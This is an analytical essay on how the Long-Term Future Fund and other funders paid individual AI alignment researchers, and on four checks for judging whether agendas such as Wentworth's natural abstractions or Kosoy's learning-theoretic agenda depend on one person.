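# Individual grants to alignment researchers and the dependence of research agendas on single people

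## What an alignment agenda is and who pays for it

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend and advance human interests, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Researchers work on it through mathematical theory and experiments on existing models.

Companies pay for much of this research, and universities host some of the rest. Philanthropists have also paid individual researchers directly, often for a year or less, to work on a question the researcher chose. One worry is that these grants tie a line of research to the grant holder. When that person takes a job, changes subject or fails to get another grant, the work stops or shrinks because nobody else knows how to continue it.

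### Agendas and their originators

A research agenda is a connected programme of questions and methods that people pursue over years. A paper or a six-month project can belong to an agenda without being one. John Wentworth, for example, received grants for two projects that are part of one larger agenda. In November 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grant programme that pools donations from the effective altruism movement, gave him $30,000 to build a theory of abstraction (Habryka, 2019). In 2021 it gave him $35,000 to develop tools for testing the "natural abstraction hypothesis" (EA Funds, *May 2021*, 2021). The hypothesis is roughly that very different minds, human or artificial, will summarise the world with much the same concepts. If it is true, researchers can hope to find human concepts inside an AI system and use them to specify what the system should do.

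Wentworth originated that agenda and worked on it as an independent researcher, someone who has no employer or university post and usually lives on grants.

An agenda is person-bound if one named person's departure would end it or most of its output. Nearly every agenda starts out that way, since somebody has to have the idea, so this is not alarming in the first year, but it is more of a problem after five. The name attached to an agenda is a poor guide to whether it is person-bound. Whether Wentworth's agenda is person-bound depends on who else works on it and would continue without him, which cannot be determined from a list of grants.

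### Where the research happens and how money gets there

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay alignment researchers salaries with money from investors, customers or a parent company. A manager there can assign a second person to a researcher's project without asking an outside funder, and can also cancel the project.

A principal investigator (PI) is the professor who leads a university research group and holds its grants. The university normally pays the PI's salary, and the PI looks for money for doctoral students, postdocs and engineers. Students can also bring their own funding. Adam Gleave, an LTFF manager, listed government fellowships, university bursaries, private endowments and advisors' research grants as the usual sources, and thought most of the students his fund would want to support could get one of these. Philanthropies also fund academic research. The Future of Life Institute,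 a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, announced a multi-million-dollar programme in January 2015 for researchers in academic and other nonprofit institutions, and ran a second round with its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2018). Open Philanthropy, a large funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, put $1,245,000 into fellowships for doctoral students in a single year (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, 2018).

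Individuals and small nonprofits depend almost entirely on donations, and a single donor can supply a large share of a small nonprofit's budget. In 2020 the LTFF gave $75,000 to AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop. The grant was about a fifth of the nonprofit's budget, according to EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020). A year earlier, the fund's managers noted that Ought, a nonprofit trying to apply alignment ideas in real products, got nearly all its money from two sources.

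The arrangement for an individual is simpler still. In *Funding for alignment research* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered some of his own money on typical terms. He expected to pay $10,000 a month for one to twelve months of full-time work. A nonprofit would pay the recipient as a contractor, and the first application could be as short as a paragraph.

An individual grant can fund someone who works inside an institution. In 2020 the LTFF gave Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer, up to $150,000 for a doctorate at Cambridge, and in 2021 it gave Amon Elders $250,000 for a doctorate in computer science. These were individual grants because the funder chose a named person and paid that person's costs, but both recipients were to work inside a university. The number of individual grants therefore does not show how many researchers work alone.

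### How funders came to pay individuals

Christiano ran a small early scheme. By August 2017 he had allocated $70,000 and planned to bring the year's total to about $120,000. The three awards he listed were each $10,000 or $20,000. He expected the money to go to topics outside the usual machine learning paradigms or to researchers with unusual backgrounds, and he admitted he would probably favour areas he already understood. He also thought many people should turn down this kind of funding and take a more conventional job.

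The LTFF was then funding organisations. Its first grant, in March 2017, gave $14,838 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new nonprofit that offered researchers administrative and technical help. One reason for the grant, according to EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017), was that the fund's manager knew the founder and believed he could make it work, so even a grant to an organisation could rest partly on confidence in one person. In the next round, in August 2018, Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund alone, divided about $917,000 among four organisations. More than half went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment work. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) explains that he suggested the organisations spend the money on saving their staff's time, and that he left out university groups because he thought university rules would get in the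 way.

Later that year the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which ran the fund, replaced Beckstead with a team of five and kept him on as an adviser. CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* argues mainly that a team knows more people than a single manager and has more time to vet potential grants. When a reader pressed the point, CEA also agreed that complaints from donors had done a good deal to prompt the change.

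The new team's first round of grants, in November 2018, came to $95,500 and did not yet pay researchers directly. MIRI and Ought together received $50,000, and the rest went to a summer school, a forecasting website and a one-day meeting at a machine learning conference. More than 50 smaller projects had applied in a very short window, and the managers would have liked to fund about $250,000 worth of them, according to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018).

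In the spring of 2019 the fund gave out $875,150, and EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants, eighteen of them under a person's name. Not all of these people were researchers; one grant paid for YouTube videos on alignment and another for a community hub in Moscow. But three recipients got $30,000 each for independent theoretical work whose quality MIRI researchers were to judge, and Alex Turner, a doctoral student who was supporting himself by teaching, got the same amount to spend more time on alignment. Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* calls the fund under its new managers "a different, more active beast" and its grants generally more speculative. For the next round, EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) lists $10,000 for Joar Skalse to learn machine learning before starting on safety research. Wentworth's first grant came that November.

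By September 2020 this had become a policy. The managers said they would continue to favour small projects and individuals over large organisations, because private donors cannot easily give money to a single researcher and Open Philanthropy was less active in small grants. They did not claim that working alone was the best way to do research. In the same report, Gleave said he set a fairly high bar for independent research because he believed most people get more done inside an organisation.

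The sums grew quickly after that. The fund's first report of 2021 covered 27 grants worth about $1.65 million, and its second, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), covered another 18 worth $982,469. Some of the money now came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave $675,000 through another programme, the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

When the LTFF began, few others were making grants in AI safety, as one of its managers recalled in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the notice of its closure in 2026. Several other funders have since built large programmes. In 2025 Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million in five months on a single call for technical proposals, with grants ranging from small sums for computing to seed money for organisations. The LTFF's successor, the *Transformative AI Fund*, still takes applications from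 individuals.

### The claim as a chain

The worry about these grants can be set out in three steps:

1. A grant pays one person to pursue an agenda.
2. It pays nobody else to learn the work.
3. When that person leaves, the work ends.

Individual grants mostly pay for one person's time. The LTFF's appeal to donors, *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, estimated that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of work, split between career changes and independent research.

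It is less clear that nobody else learns the work, because an employer may be paying someone else to do it. Joe Collman, an independent researcher, received $10,000 and then $25,000 from the LTFF to work on AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot flaws in their arguments. By the second grant he was collaborating with Beth Barnes at OpenAI, where the proposal had originated. If Collman had stopped, work on debate would have continued there. Grants like his add a contributor to somebody else's agenda. An agenda depends most on a grantee who also originated it, as Wentworth did.

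Leaving does not always end the work either, because a researcher can take an agenda to a new job. This matters because funders often wanted people to leave. Gleave hoped that the grant to Collman would help him prove himself to employers or other funders. Gleave also backed a year of independent research by Adam Shimi, who had just finished a doctorate in computer science, partly because Shimi was looking for a position at an organisation and the pandemic had made one hard to find. When such a grantee gets hired, the grant has succeeded, but whether the research continues depends mostly on whether the new employer wants it.

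"Funding a person" can mean choosing a grant because of who the applicant is, or paying for the applicant's own time. In the LTFF's first round of 2021, the managers picked both Wentworth and David Krueger on their records, but only Wentworth's grant, of $35,000, went solely to the recipient's own research. Krueger, who had just joined the Cambridge faculty, got up to $200,000 to buy computing for a new group and pay doctoral students who would learn from him. Gleave estimated that students from a group like Krueger's would save six months to a year of reading and orientation after they graduated.

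Part of the difference comes from who already had a salary. Cambridge employed Krueger, so a donor's money could go entirely to students and machines. Someone with no employer has to spend the first part of any grant on rent and food, and a grant of about $30,000 leaves little for anything else. Similarly, Shahar Avin already had an academic post when he received a smaller grant of $40,000 in 2019, largely to hire a research assistant. A small grant to an unsalaried researcher will tend to fund only that researcher, even if the funder would like a second person to learn the work.

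A funder who chooses grantees by the person may have no view on whether an agenda should continue if its author loses interest, and so no particular reason to pay for a second person to work on it. Oliver Habryka, the manager who recommended Turner's 2019 grant, wrote that he was endorsing the way Turner did research and not his research direction, which Habryka doubted would lead to much. In 2020 he recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of general AI and its alignment. He said in EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020) that he did not fully understand the agenda and had relied on other researchers' opinions of it. This is a reasonable way to pick grantees in a field where few people can judge the work.

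Funding a group does not remove the dependence on single people either. The LTFF supported the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the best-established university group in the field. In 2020 Habryka was unsure what the group would amount to after Rohin Shah left, because he attributed so much of its value to Shah. He mostly credited Shah with explaining other people's research and building up the field, and a group of doctoral students does not automatically take over that work when the person doing it leaves.

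## How to tell whether an agenda depends on one person

Nobody can take a researcher away just to see whether the work carries on, so a funder has to make an estimate while the researcher is still there. Four checks help, and most of the information they need is public:

1. List everything that came out on the agenda in the past year, and work out what share has the originator as an author.
2. Count the people, apart from the originator, who draw a salary or a grant to work on it.
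3. Look for work on the agenda that other people published without the originator.
4. Ask whether a newcomer could start from what the researchers have written down.

Any of these can mislead, which is easier to see with real agendas. The best public data is in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of about 70 agendas with some 800 links, by the consultancy Arb Research. Most entries have a summary, some names, a list of funders and the outputs from the year to 30 November 2025. Many also have an estimate of staff in full-time equivalents, where two people working half their time count as one. Coefficient Giving, which funds many of these agendas, paid for the catalogue.

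Five research agendas show the range. John Wentworth began the work on natural abstractions, and Vanessa Kosoy began the learning-theoretic agenda. In his work on brain-like AGI safety, Steven Byrnes is trying to identify the brain circuits that give people their social and moral instincts, so that designers could give an AI something similar. Researchers working on tiling agents study how an AI could modify itself without losing its goals. Sparse coding splits the activity inside a language model into separate features that people can interpret.

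| Agenda | Estimated staff | People named | Funders listed | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 | 1 | Astera Institute | Byrnes, 1 to 3 of 6 |
| Tiling agents | 1–10 | 1 | none | Abram Demski, 2 of 4 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AISI, Coefficient Giving | Kosoy, 2 or 3 of 6 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 5 | none | Wentworth, 1 or 2 of 10 |
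| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 9 | "everyone, roughly" | Gonçalo Paulo, 4 or 5 of 44 |

ARIA is a British government research agency, and UK AISI is the government's AI Security Institute. The ranges in the last column allow for a few outputs with no listed author. The catalogue lists no single originator for sparse coding, so its figure is for the most frequent first author.

### The originator's share of the outputs

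If an agenda is person-bound when one person's departure would remove most of its output, the natural threshold is half of that output. None of the five agendas exceeds it. Demski wrote exactly half of the outputs on tiling agents, and Byrnes and Kosoy each wrote at most half of the outputs on theirs. Wentworth's share of natural abstractions is about the same as Paulo's share of sparse coding, which has 50 to 100 people working on it and at least 36 different first authors.

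That result is misleading because the reviewers grouped the links by topic. The natural abstractions entry includes a paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues on the "Platonic representation hypothesis" and one by Ilia Sucholutsky and colleagues on "representational alignment". Both are about how different minds or models come to represent the world, but neither group would obviously take over Wentworth's theory if he stopped. His own paper in the entry, written with David Lorell, is about "natural latents". If the agenda is the theory of natural latents, he is an author of everything in the entry that clearly belongs to it.

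Brain-like AGI safety has the same problem. Three of its six outputs are by other people, including Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit. His piece argues against reinforcement learning, and he seems unlikely to take over a study of the brain's social instincts. Counting other people's outputs is useful only after deciding which outputs belong to the agenda. A reasonable rule is to include an output if it uses the originator's definitions or addresses the originator's question.

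A topic heading can also leave out work that would end if its originator left. Arb Research lists Wentworth's "What Is The Alignment Problem?" under agent foundations, and his proposal for getting AI systems to accept being shut down, again with Lorell, under corrigibility. Someone who looked only under natural abstractions would miss both.

Shortened author lists can make an agenda look less dependent on one person than it is. The catalogue cuts most long lists to the first author and "et al.", and in machine learning the senior researcher usually comes last, so that name is often missing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is named on two of the sparse coding outputs, but he could be an author of many more. A junior researcher may lead each paper while one supervisor chooses all the projects, so it is worth opening the papers and counting every author.

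Small agendas have so few outputs that a single post can change whether they seem to depend on one person. One of the four outputs on tiling agents is also listed under using AI systems to supervise the improvement of other AI systems. Without it, Demski's share rises from half to two thirds. If one more outsider had published a post, his share would have fallen to 40%. One of the six outputs on the learning-theoretic agenda is a category page on the forum LessWrong, which barely counts as research.

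### Who else draws a salary or a grant

Staff numbers easily separate sparse coding from the other four agendas, which are small. They are less helpful for comparing the small agendas with each other, because an estimate of "1–10" covers both a person working alone and a fair-sized team. Alex Altair, who runs a small agent foundations project, told the reviewers in 2024 that the "1–10" beside his entry should be two, averaged over the year. Whether an agenda has one researcher or two matters far more for judging dependence than whether it has 50 or 100.

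The names listed for an agenda are a useful supplement to its headcount estimate. Arb Research estimates up to ten people for both tiling agents and natural abstractions, but it names only Demski for the first and five people for the second. The lists can be out of date or incomplete, but a funder can at least write to the people on them.

An agenda can be small without depending on one person. Arb Research estimates that 5 to 10 people work on "asymptotic guarantees", an attempt to prove that a safety method would work given enough data, training and computing power. The AI Security Institute funds the work, and Arb's entry names eight people. If one of its staff leaves, the institute can reassign others to the work, as a company could. An agenda split among three people on separate grants, with nobody responsible for the whole, may be more fragile than the number of people suggests.

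A famous researcher's involvement does not prove that an agenda depends on that person. In the 2023 edition of the review, the entry for theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, named Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. The group was trying to formalise "heuristic arguments", which explain a neural network's behaviour rigorously without being full proofs. The 2025 entry for heuristic explanations lists five outputs and five names, including Xu but not Christiano. Someone judging the work by its best-known researcher in 2023 would probably have concluded that it depended on him.

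An agenda with several funders can still depend on one person. The learning-theoretic agenda has four funders for an estimated three staff, and none of them was among the four listed in 2023, which were MIRI, the mentorship programme MATS, Effective Ventures and Lightspeed. This turnover shows that the agenda doesn't depend on any one funder, but Kosoy was there throughout, and all four current funders might lose interest if she left. The funder field can also include money for other agendas. According to a note in the 2024 edition, Kosoy received some of her money for guaranteed safe AI, a related programme that aims at mathematical assurances about what an AI system will do.

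### Work published without the originator

Checking whether other people publish work on an agenda without its originator comes closest to observing what would happen if the originator left. Kosoy's agenda does well on this check. Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's version of probability theory for agents that cannot assume any of their hypotheses is exactly true. Without Kosoy as an author, Marcus Ogren published "Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism" and Brittany Gelb published an explanation of why ordinary Bayesian reasoning is inadequate for alignment. Ogren's piece is better evidence because it extends the technical work, although someone who can explain a theory this difficult may be able to extend it later.

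An author can depend on an agenda's originator even when the originator isn't a coauthor. If Kosoy suggested the problem, checked the proofs and arranged the funding, Ogren's paper would not show that the work could go on without Kosoy. A funder should ask Ogren about this, because the answer could reverse the conclusion.

James Payor's "Working through a small tiling result" is clearly about tiling agents, Demski's subject. On natural abstractions, Sam Eisenstat's "Condensation: a theory of concepts", which Demski has also written about, might continue Wentworth's agenda or compete with it. If Wentworth left, research on how minds form concepts would go on, but Lorell might be the only person left defending Wentworth's particular answer. Whether that counts as a loss depends on whether the funder meant to support research on the question or Wentworth's answer to it.

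An outsider's critique of an agenda is evidence that someone else can understand the work, but it is weak evidence about whether the critic would want to continue it. David Matolcsi, for example, has written critiques of both Kosoy's agenda and the Alignment Research Center's, so he must have learned a good deal about each.

A young agenda will often fail this check because nobody else has had time to join. The check can also miss people who continue the work privately. Arb Research used only public information, so an agenda that a company's staff had taken up internally would look abandoned.

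### Whether a newcomer could start from the written record

Byrnes has done more than most originators to make his work easy for others to continue. His introductory series assumes no prior knowledge. It begins with definitions and motivation, spends six posts on neuroscience and goes on to the problems he considers open. He also publishes a yearly account of what he did and what he will do next. In the latest, *My AGI safety research*, he explains that as 2025 began he had just published a sketch of how human social instincts might work in the brain, which had taken years. He expected diminishing returns from more neuroscience, so he turned to the technical alignment problem. Someone who wanted to continue the neuroscience would therefore know where he had left it.

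Byrnes was the only person named in his entry in 2023, when the reviewers estimated that it amounted to one person's work, and he was still the only one in 2025. A good written record lets someone else start, but it does not provide a salary or a second person to decide what comes next. When Byrnes changed his mind about neuroscience, the agenda's main effort changed too.

An introduction to an agenda is stronger evidence that others understand it when it isn't written by the originator, who may not notice what is missing. Gelb's introduction to Kosoy's agenda is useful for this reason, especially as even Habryka, who backed her grant, had not fully understood the agenda. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner likewise summarized and critiqued Wentworth's work on natural abstractions in 2023. Arb Research links to no agenda statement for tiling agents, but Demski may simply have set out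 the questions in his papers.

The best evidence that an agenda does not depend on its originator would be someone who started by reading about it and later published work the originator considered correct. Public lists do not record how people learned a subject, so a funder would have to ask around.

### Weighing the checks

When the checks disagree, work done without the originator should count most and the originator's share of outputs least, because that share depends heavily on where the reviewer draws the agenda's boundary. On that weighting, Byrnes's agenda looks the most dependent on one person of the five, even though it is the best documented. Kosoy's looks less dependent than a staff of three would suggest, if Ogren and Gelb do work independently. Tiling agents has only four outputs, which are too few to settle the question. Natural abstractions would survive as a topic if Wentworth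 left, but his own theory might not. Sparse coding does not depend on one person by any of the checks, although one supervisor could matter more than the list of first authors suggests.

### Agendas that dropped off the list

The reviewers have published an edition each year since 2023, so it is possible to see which agendas lasted. At least eleven in the 2023 edition had an estimated staff of two or fewer. Six of these still had a place in 2025, under the same heading or a broader one, and they include the agendas of Byrnes, Kosoy and Wentworth. The other five had no heading of their own by then:

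- Victor Levoso's study of whether certain models learn to do reinforcement learning while running, with $86,000 in funding
- Rubi Hudson's work on AI predictors that influence the events they predict, with $33,200
- a formal definition of disempowerment, with $60,300 for two people
- an attempt to characterise the "sharp left turn", a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow its alignment
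- Chris Lakin's work on boundaries between agents and their environment

The first four were missing from the headings for active agendas in 2024. Tamsin Leake's plan to give an AI a goal made entirely of formal mathematics had an estimated three people and at least $438,000 in 2023. It kept its heading in 2024 but not in 2025.

A missing heading can mean several things, so five out of eleven in two years may overstate the rate of loss. The sharp left turn project had finished, since the 2023 entry already linked to a postmortem. Lakin was still writing, and a piece of his appears in 2025 under a broader heading on alternatives to aligning single agents. Byrnes's agenda was missing from the 2024 edition only because the reviewers had left it out, and they put it back after he pointed this out in a comment.

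The headings have also changed. Arb Research's *Methodology* describes the 2025 agendas as "less charisma-based" and more about the type of solution than before. This probably gives a better map of the field, but it hides the agendas most likely to depend on one person by placing their work inside larger categories. The reviewers do keep a "graveyard" for agendas they know to be inactive. Its two entries in 2025 were half of Meta's FAIR laboratory and an agenda called "science of evals", so it included none of the agendas above.

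Large teams can disappear too. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research, had an estimated 30 people in the 2023 edition. By 2025 Arb Research could find no named successor to it. Work continued on one of the team's methods, weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The method has its own entry in the 2025 edition, with 2 to 20 staff and four outputs, none of which has a first author among the four Superalignment researchers named in 2023.

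### How far to trust the data

The reviewers call their work shallow. They are not specialists in most of the topics, and they spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. They also think they mostly capture "legible" work, the kind that researchers can already write papers about, so an originator who mainly talks to collaborators and shares drafts will look less productive than one who posts every week. The number of links grew from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the reviewers searched harder, so a rise in an agenda's outputs between editions may reflect a more thorough search.

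Some entries contain errors that would make a count inaccurate. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with an entry for "neglected approaches" to alignment, found that all three of its listed outputs had working links but titles that matched no real paper or post. The one listed critique did not exist, and its web address was a placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles and could not tell how many other entries had the same problem. The reviewers had used language models to collect, filter and pre-sort links, one simple task at a time, but they maintain that they wrote the review themselves. Anyone computing an author's share from the list would need to open every link first.

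The entries for the small agendas may be more reliable than that suggests, because the reviewers thanked Byrnes, Kosoy and Wentworth, among others, for feedback. But an originator is likely to notice a missing paper of their own sooner than one by a stranger.

No 2026 edition of the list had appeared by early October 2026. The last one covers work up to the end of November 2025, so another on the same schedule would come out around the end of 2026. One reviewer has mentioned replacing the annual list with a continuously updated one. The reviewers could then fix mistakes like the omission of Byrnes faster, but readers couldn't see from the list which agendas had disappeared unless the reviewers kept dated copies.

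## What a small individual grant pays for and what it leaves out

Whether a second person joins an agenda depends partly on what its funding can pay for. The LTFF's managers published their reasons for many of their grants, so one grant can be examined in detail. In 2021 the fund gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research. This was close to the average for that round and well above the fund's lifetime average.

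| Period | Grants | Total | Average per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 21 | $875,150 | $41,700 |
| August 2019 | 13 | $415,697 | $32,000 |
| Early 2021 | 27 | $1,650,795 | $61,100 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,200 |
| 2017 to 2026 | over 820 | just under $35 million | about $42,700 |

The totals come from the fund's payout reports, except the last, which EA Funds gave in 2026 when it announced the fund's successor. Each average is the total divided by the number of grants, including grants to organisations, which tend to be bigger. Three organisations received $250,000 of the April 2019 money, and without them the average for that round falls to about $34,700.

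Stipends for similar work varied a great deal. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $30,000 for Zhengbo Xiang to spend 18 months studying and developing an agenda on corrigibility, and $220,000 for one year of research by Alex Turner, eleven times as much per month. Most of the stipends listed lasted three to twelve months, though one paid $1,200 for 40 hours of work to finish a paper.

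### Applying

Shimi finished his doctorate in distributed computing in 2020. Since the middle of that year he had been working with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, and had written several posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work. He proposed to formalise "goal-directedness" by precisely defining what it means for a system to pursue a goal. He also planned to keep summarising other people's research.

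John Wentworth writes in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that he spent about a day on each application to the fund and usually had a decision in about a month. He also passes on Oliver Habryka's rough model of how people got alignment grants. A few showed through the application alone that they understood the problem and had a sensible strategy. Others had a reference from someone the fund's managers trusted, or had published something online that showed the same understanding. Wentworth expected most newcomers to get funded through their public writing.

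Judging an applicant by references and past posts already ties the grant to that person. If Shimi had wanted a colleague to take over halfway through, the managers would have had to judge the colleague from scratch.

The fund could also pay people who had no research agenda. Under the eligibility rules that Bergal and colleagues published in 2023, applicants had to show they had the skills for the work they planned. A grant could support a promising project or career development, such as courses, conference travel and time to study.

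### How the managers chose

The fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, or 50.0% excluding those the managers rejected at the first look. The median applicant waited 29 days for a response. Bergal and colleagues also report 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, or nearly 1,200 over the whole period. The 327 grants paid are only 27% of that total. The 37.4% rate may exclude applications that people had withdrawn or that the managers had not yet decided.

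The fund's standard changed with its income. When money became scarcer at the end of 2022, the managers raised the standard enough that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would not have qualified. An applicant's chances therefore depended partly on when they applied.

Adam Gleave recommended Shimi's grant. Hubinger, a guest manager that round, did not vote on it because he collaborated with Shimi. Gleave thought the research worthwhile because he had liked Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness and expected that trying to define the concept would expose hidden assumptions, even if nobody found a definition that everyone accepted. According to the 2021 report from EA Funds, Shimi met Gleave's high standard for independent research partly because he had research experience from his doctorate and about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Hubinger.

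Gleave's main doubt was also about Shimi. Shimi's distributed computing papers had only six citations, and Gleave did not know that field well enough to judge them. In giving his reasons, he did not address whether anyone would continue the work on goal-directedness once Shimi found a job.

Other managers relied even more on what they knew of the person. In 2019 Alex Zhu recommended the three grants for theoretical work that MIRI researchers were to judge. He thought the recipients' research directions were promising, and for each he gave the same second reason: "I personally learn a lot about AI safety every time I talk with him" (EA Funds published the reasons in full). One of the three had co-founded a company with Zhu. Knowing someone personally gives a grantmaker information about them, but another funder would find it hard to check.

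Hubinger went further in 2021. He found Wentworth's project exciting, but he would have supported the grant even if he had not, because he wanted researchers with a good record to have "a sort of tenure" that let them work on ideas other people doubted. Two MIRI researchers also thought highly of Wentworth, and four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score. Hubinger's principle is a good way to protect unusual ideas, but it also means that the grant depends on the researcher more than the project. If Wentworth had dropped natural abstractions, the reason for paying him would still have held.

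Habryka backed Turner and Kosoy again in 2023, with much the same reservations as before. He called the grants to Turner "probably among the best grants the LTFF has made in recent years". Turner had got more insight from an approach than Habryka thought it contained, and Habryka wanted to reward work that showed he might have been wrong. He also recommended $100,000 to cover half of Kosoy's stipend for two years, with MIRI paying the other half, although he had not found anyone else who could explain Kosoy's agenda to him fairly simply.

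That last remark is a warning, by the checks in the previous section, that the agenda depended on Kosoy. Habryka reasonably treated it as a reason not to trust his own predictions about the research. But the whole grant went to Kosoy's stipend, so none of it paid for a second person to learn to explain the theory.

Some decisions worked differently. Thomas Larsen, another manager, assessed a project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems by asking whether success would help with alignment and how likely the team was to succeed. Hubinger backed Marc-Everin Carauleanu, whom none of the managers knew, largely because he liked the proposed project on how altruism evolved. That grant was only $2,491, and Hubinger noted that he could accept more uncertainty for a small sum.

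### From the decision to the final report

In 2019 the managers could only recommend grants, and CEA then checked whether each one fitted its charitable purposes and whether it could make the payment. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) put the recommendations at $923,150, $48,000 more than the fund paid out. The fund did not pay two of the grants, one of which had failed the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and private donors funded both people instead. Funding an individual is therefore less simple than the one-day application suggests. In the fund's 2026 closure notice, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its last head counted grants to individuals among those that could be legally complex for CEA.

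Grantees had a lot of freedom in how they used the money. Habryka said in 2019 that they had to spend it on the project they had applied for "in some fashion" and obey any legal restrictions from CEA. They were not required to use it the way he hoped they would.

Grantees did have to report on their work to some degree, since Nuño Sempere mentions reviews that they sent to CEA. Some grants were checked more closely. Josh Jacobson, who asked for $106,000 for a year of research on ways to make people safer and more productive, got half at the start and would get the rest only if his progress report after six months was satisfactory. A committee of several funders set that condition, while Gleave set no similar condition on Shimi's grant.

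A funder can tell from a progress report whether the grantee is working, but the report does little for a successor, who would need the unfinished proofs, the failed attempts and some idea of what to try next. The managers' published conditions for these grants did not require recipients to hand anything over to another researcher. The managers could easily have added this requirement, since they already asked for reports.

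### What $60,000 bought

Shimi's grant paid him $5,000 a month for a year, which let him do research while he looked for a job. The fund expected grantees to work full time, and in 2023 it commonly offered them about 70% of what it thought they would earn in industry.

A grant is worth less than a salary of the same size. Bergal and colleagues acknowledge that the fund's grants came without health insurance, an office or operational support. Habryka thought self-employed people should receive roughly 20% to 40% more than employees to make up for costs like these. On that estimate, Shimi's $60,000 grant was equivalent to a salary of $43,000 to $50,000, and it left little money for hiring anybody.

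The weekly hour with Hubinger was the only regular way anyone else learned what Shimi was doing. An hour a week is enough for a good mentor to notice when a project is going wrong, and perhaps to describe the project to someone else later, but not to continue it. The arrangement was also informal, so it depended on Hubinger's goodwill.

Shimi's grant was far too small to pay for a doctoral student. Amon Elders's doctorate cost the fund more than four times as much as Shimi's year. Unlike David Krueger, Shimi also had no university affiliation, so even a student who wanted to work on goal-directedness could not have enrolled with him.

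Funding a second researcher was more realistic, but through a separate grant. In September 2022 the fund gave Gunnar Zarncke $16,600 for a one-year project based on Steven Byrnes's ideas about human social instincts. Of the five agendas compared earlier, Byrnes's depended most on one person. Paying someone else to work on it cost the fund little more than a quarter as much as Shimi's year. In 2021 the fund also gave David Reber $3,273 to extend Michael Cohen's design for AI agents that act cautiously when uncertain. Hubinger had doubts about the project but trusted Cohen, who was keen to work with Reber.

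The fund also paid teams. In March 2023 it gave four people $167,480, or about $42,000 each, to continue a joint project for six months, and it gave Turner's team of five $115,411. Small grants can therefore pay for more than one person on the same agenda, but the fund had no routine for arranging this. It chose among the applications it received, so a second researcher had to think of applying.

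Gleave, one of the managers, wrote about extra money for doctoral students and said he would rather have ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research than eleven who each produce one. The total is the same, but each extra person adds communication overhead, and a field's reputation depends on the average quality of its members. This makes sense for a whole field, where losing one researcher in ten is hardly worse than losing one in eleven. But when an agenda has only one researcher, only adding a second protects it from being lost entirely if the first one leaves.

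The grant did not give Shimi an institutional post either. When an independent researcher stops, no employer has a reason to look for a replacement. The funder could look for one, but by then the money has usually been spent.

Working alone also makes it harder to find readers. In 2021 Daniel Eth, a guest manager, recommended $80,401 for Tegan McCaslin, who studied how AI might develop and had already had two grants for independent work. He warned that independent researchers can drift away from what a field needs to know, that they get little feedback, and that their work tends to get less attention than it deserves because no organisation circulates it. Eth thought McCaslin had avoided the first problem but not the last, and he suggested publishing more unfinished work. That would also help a possible successor, who would need to know about the research to take it over.

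### Why funders chose this form

Speed is the simplest reason to make small grants. The new fund that replaced the LTFF wants to reply quickly because people who cannot get money in time may take a safer option, such as a doctorate or a secure job. EA Funds also argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs, and that many large funders do not make grants that small. The new fund expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest. If so, it makes sense to give small amounts to many people and accept applications from anyone at any time, because the best projects may be ones no funder would have thought to ask for.

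Paying for a second person on every agenda would cut the number of agendas such a fund could try. That is a serious drawback when the strategy is to make many small bets, since most of the agendas will turn out not to be worth passing on to a successor. The argument is much weaker for agendas that have already done well, and by then the funder knows which ones those are.

Some people saw one person per agenda as an advantage. In the comments on *How to turn money into AI safety?*, one reader argued that nobody yet knew how to frame the alignment problem, so many people should explore different directions without a shared curriculum, or a shared supervisor who might get them all attached to the same way of thinking. Another reader thought existing organisations could not absorb many more people because they did not understand the problem well enough to divide it into pieces. If that is right,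 it explains why the money went to individuals, and it means a second researcher on the same agenda would have been hard to use, whoever paid.

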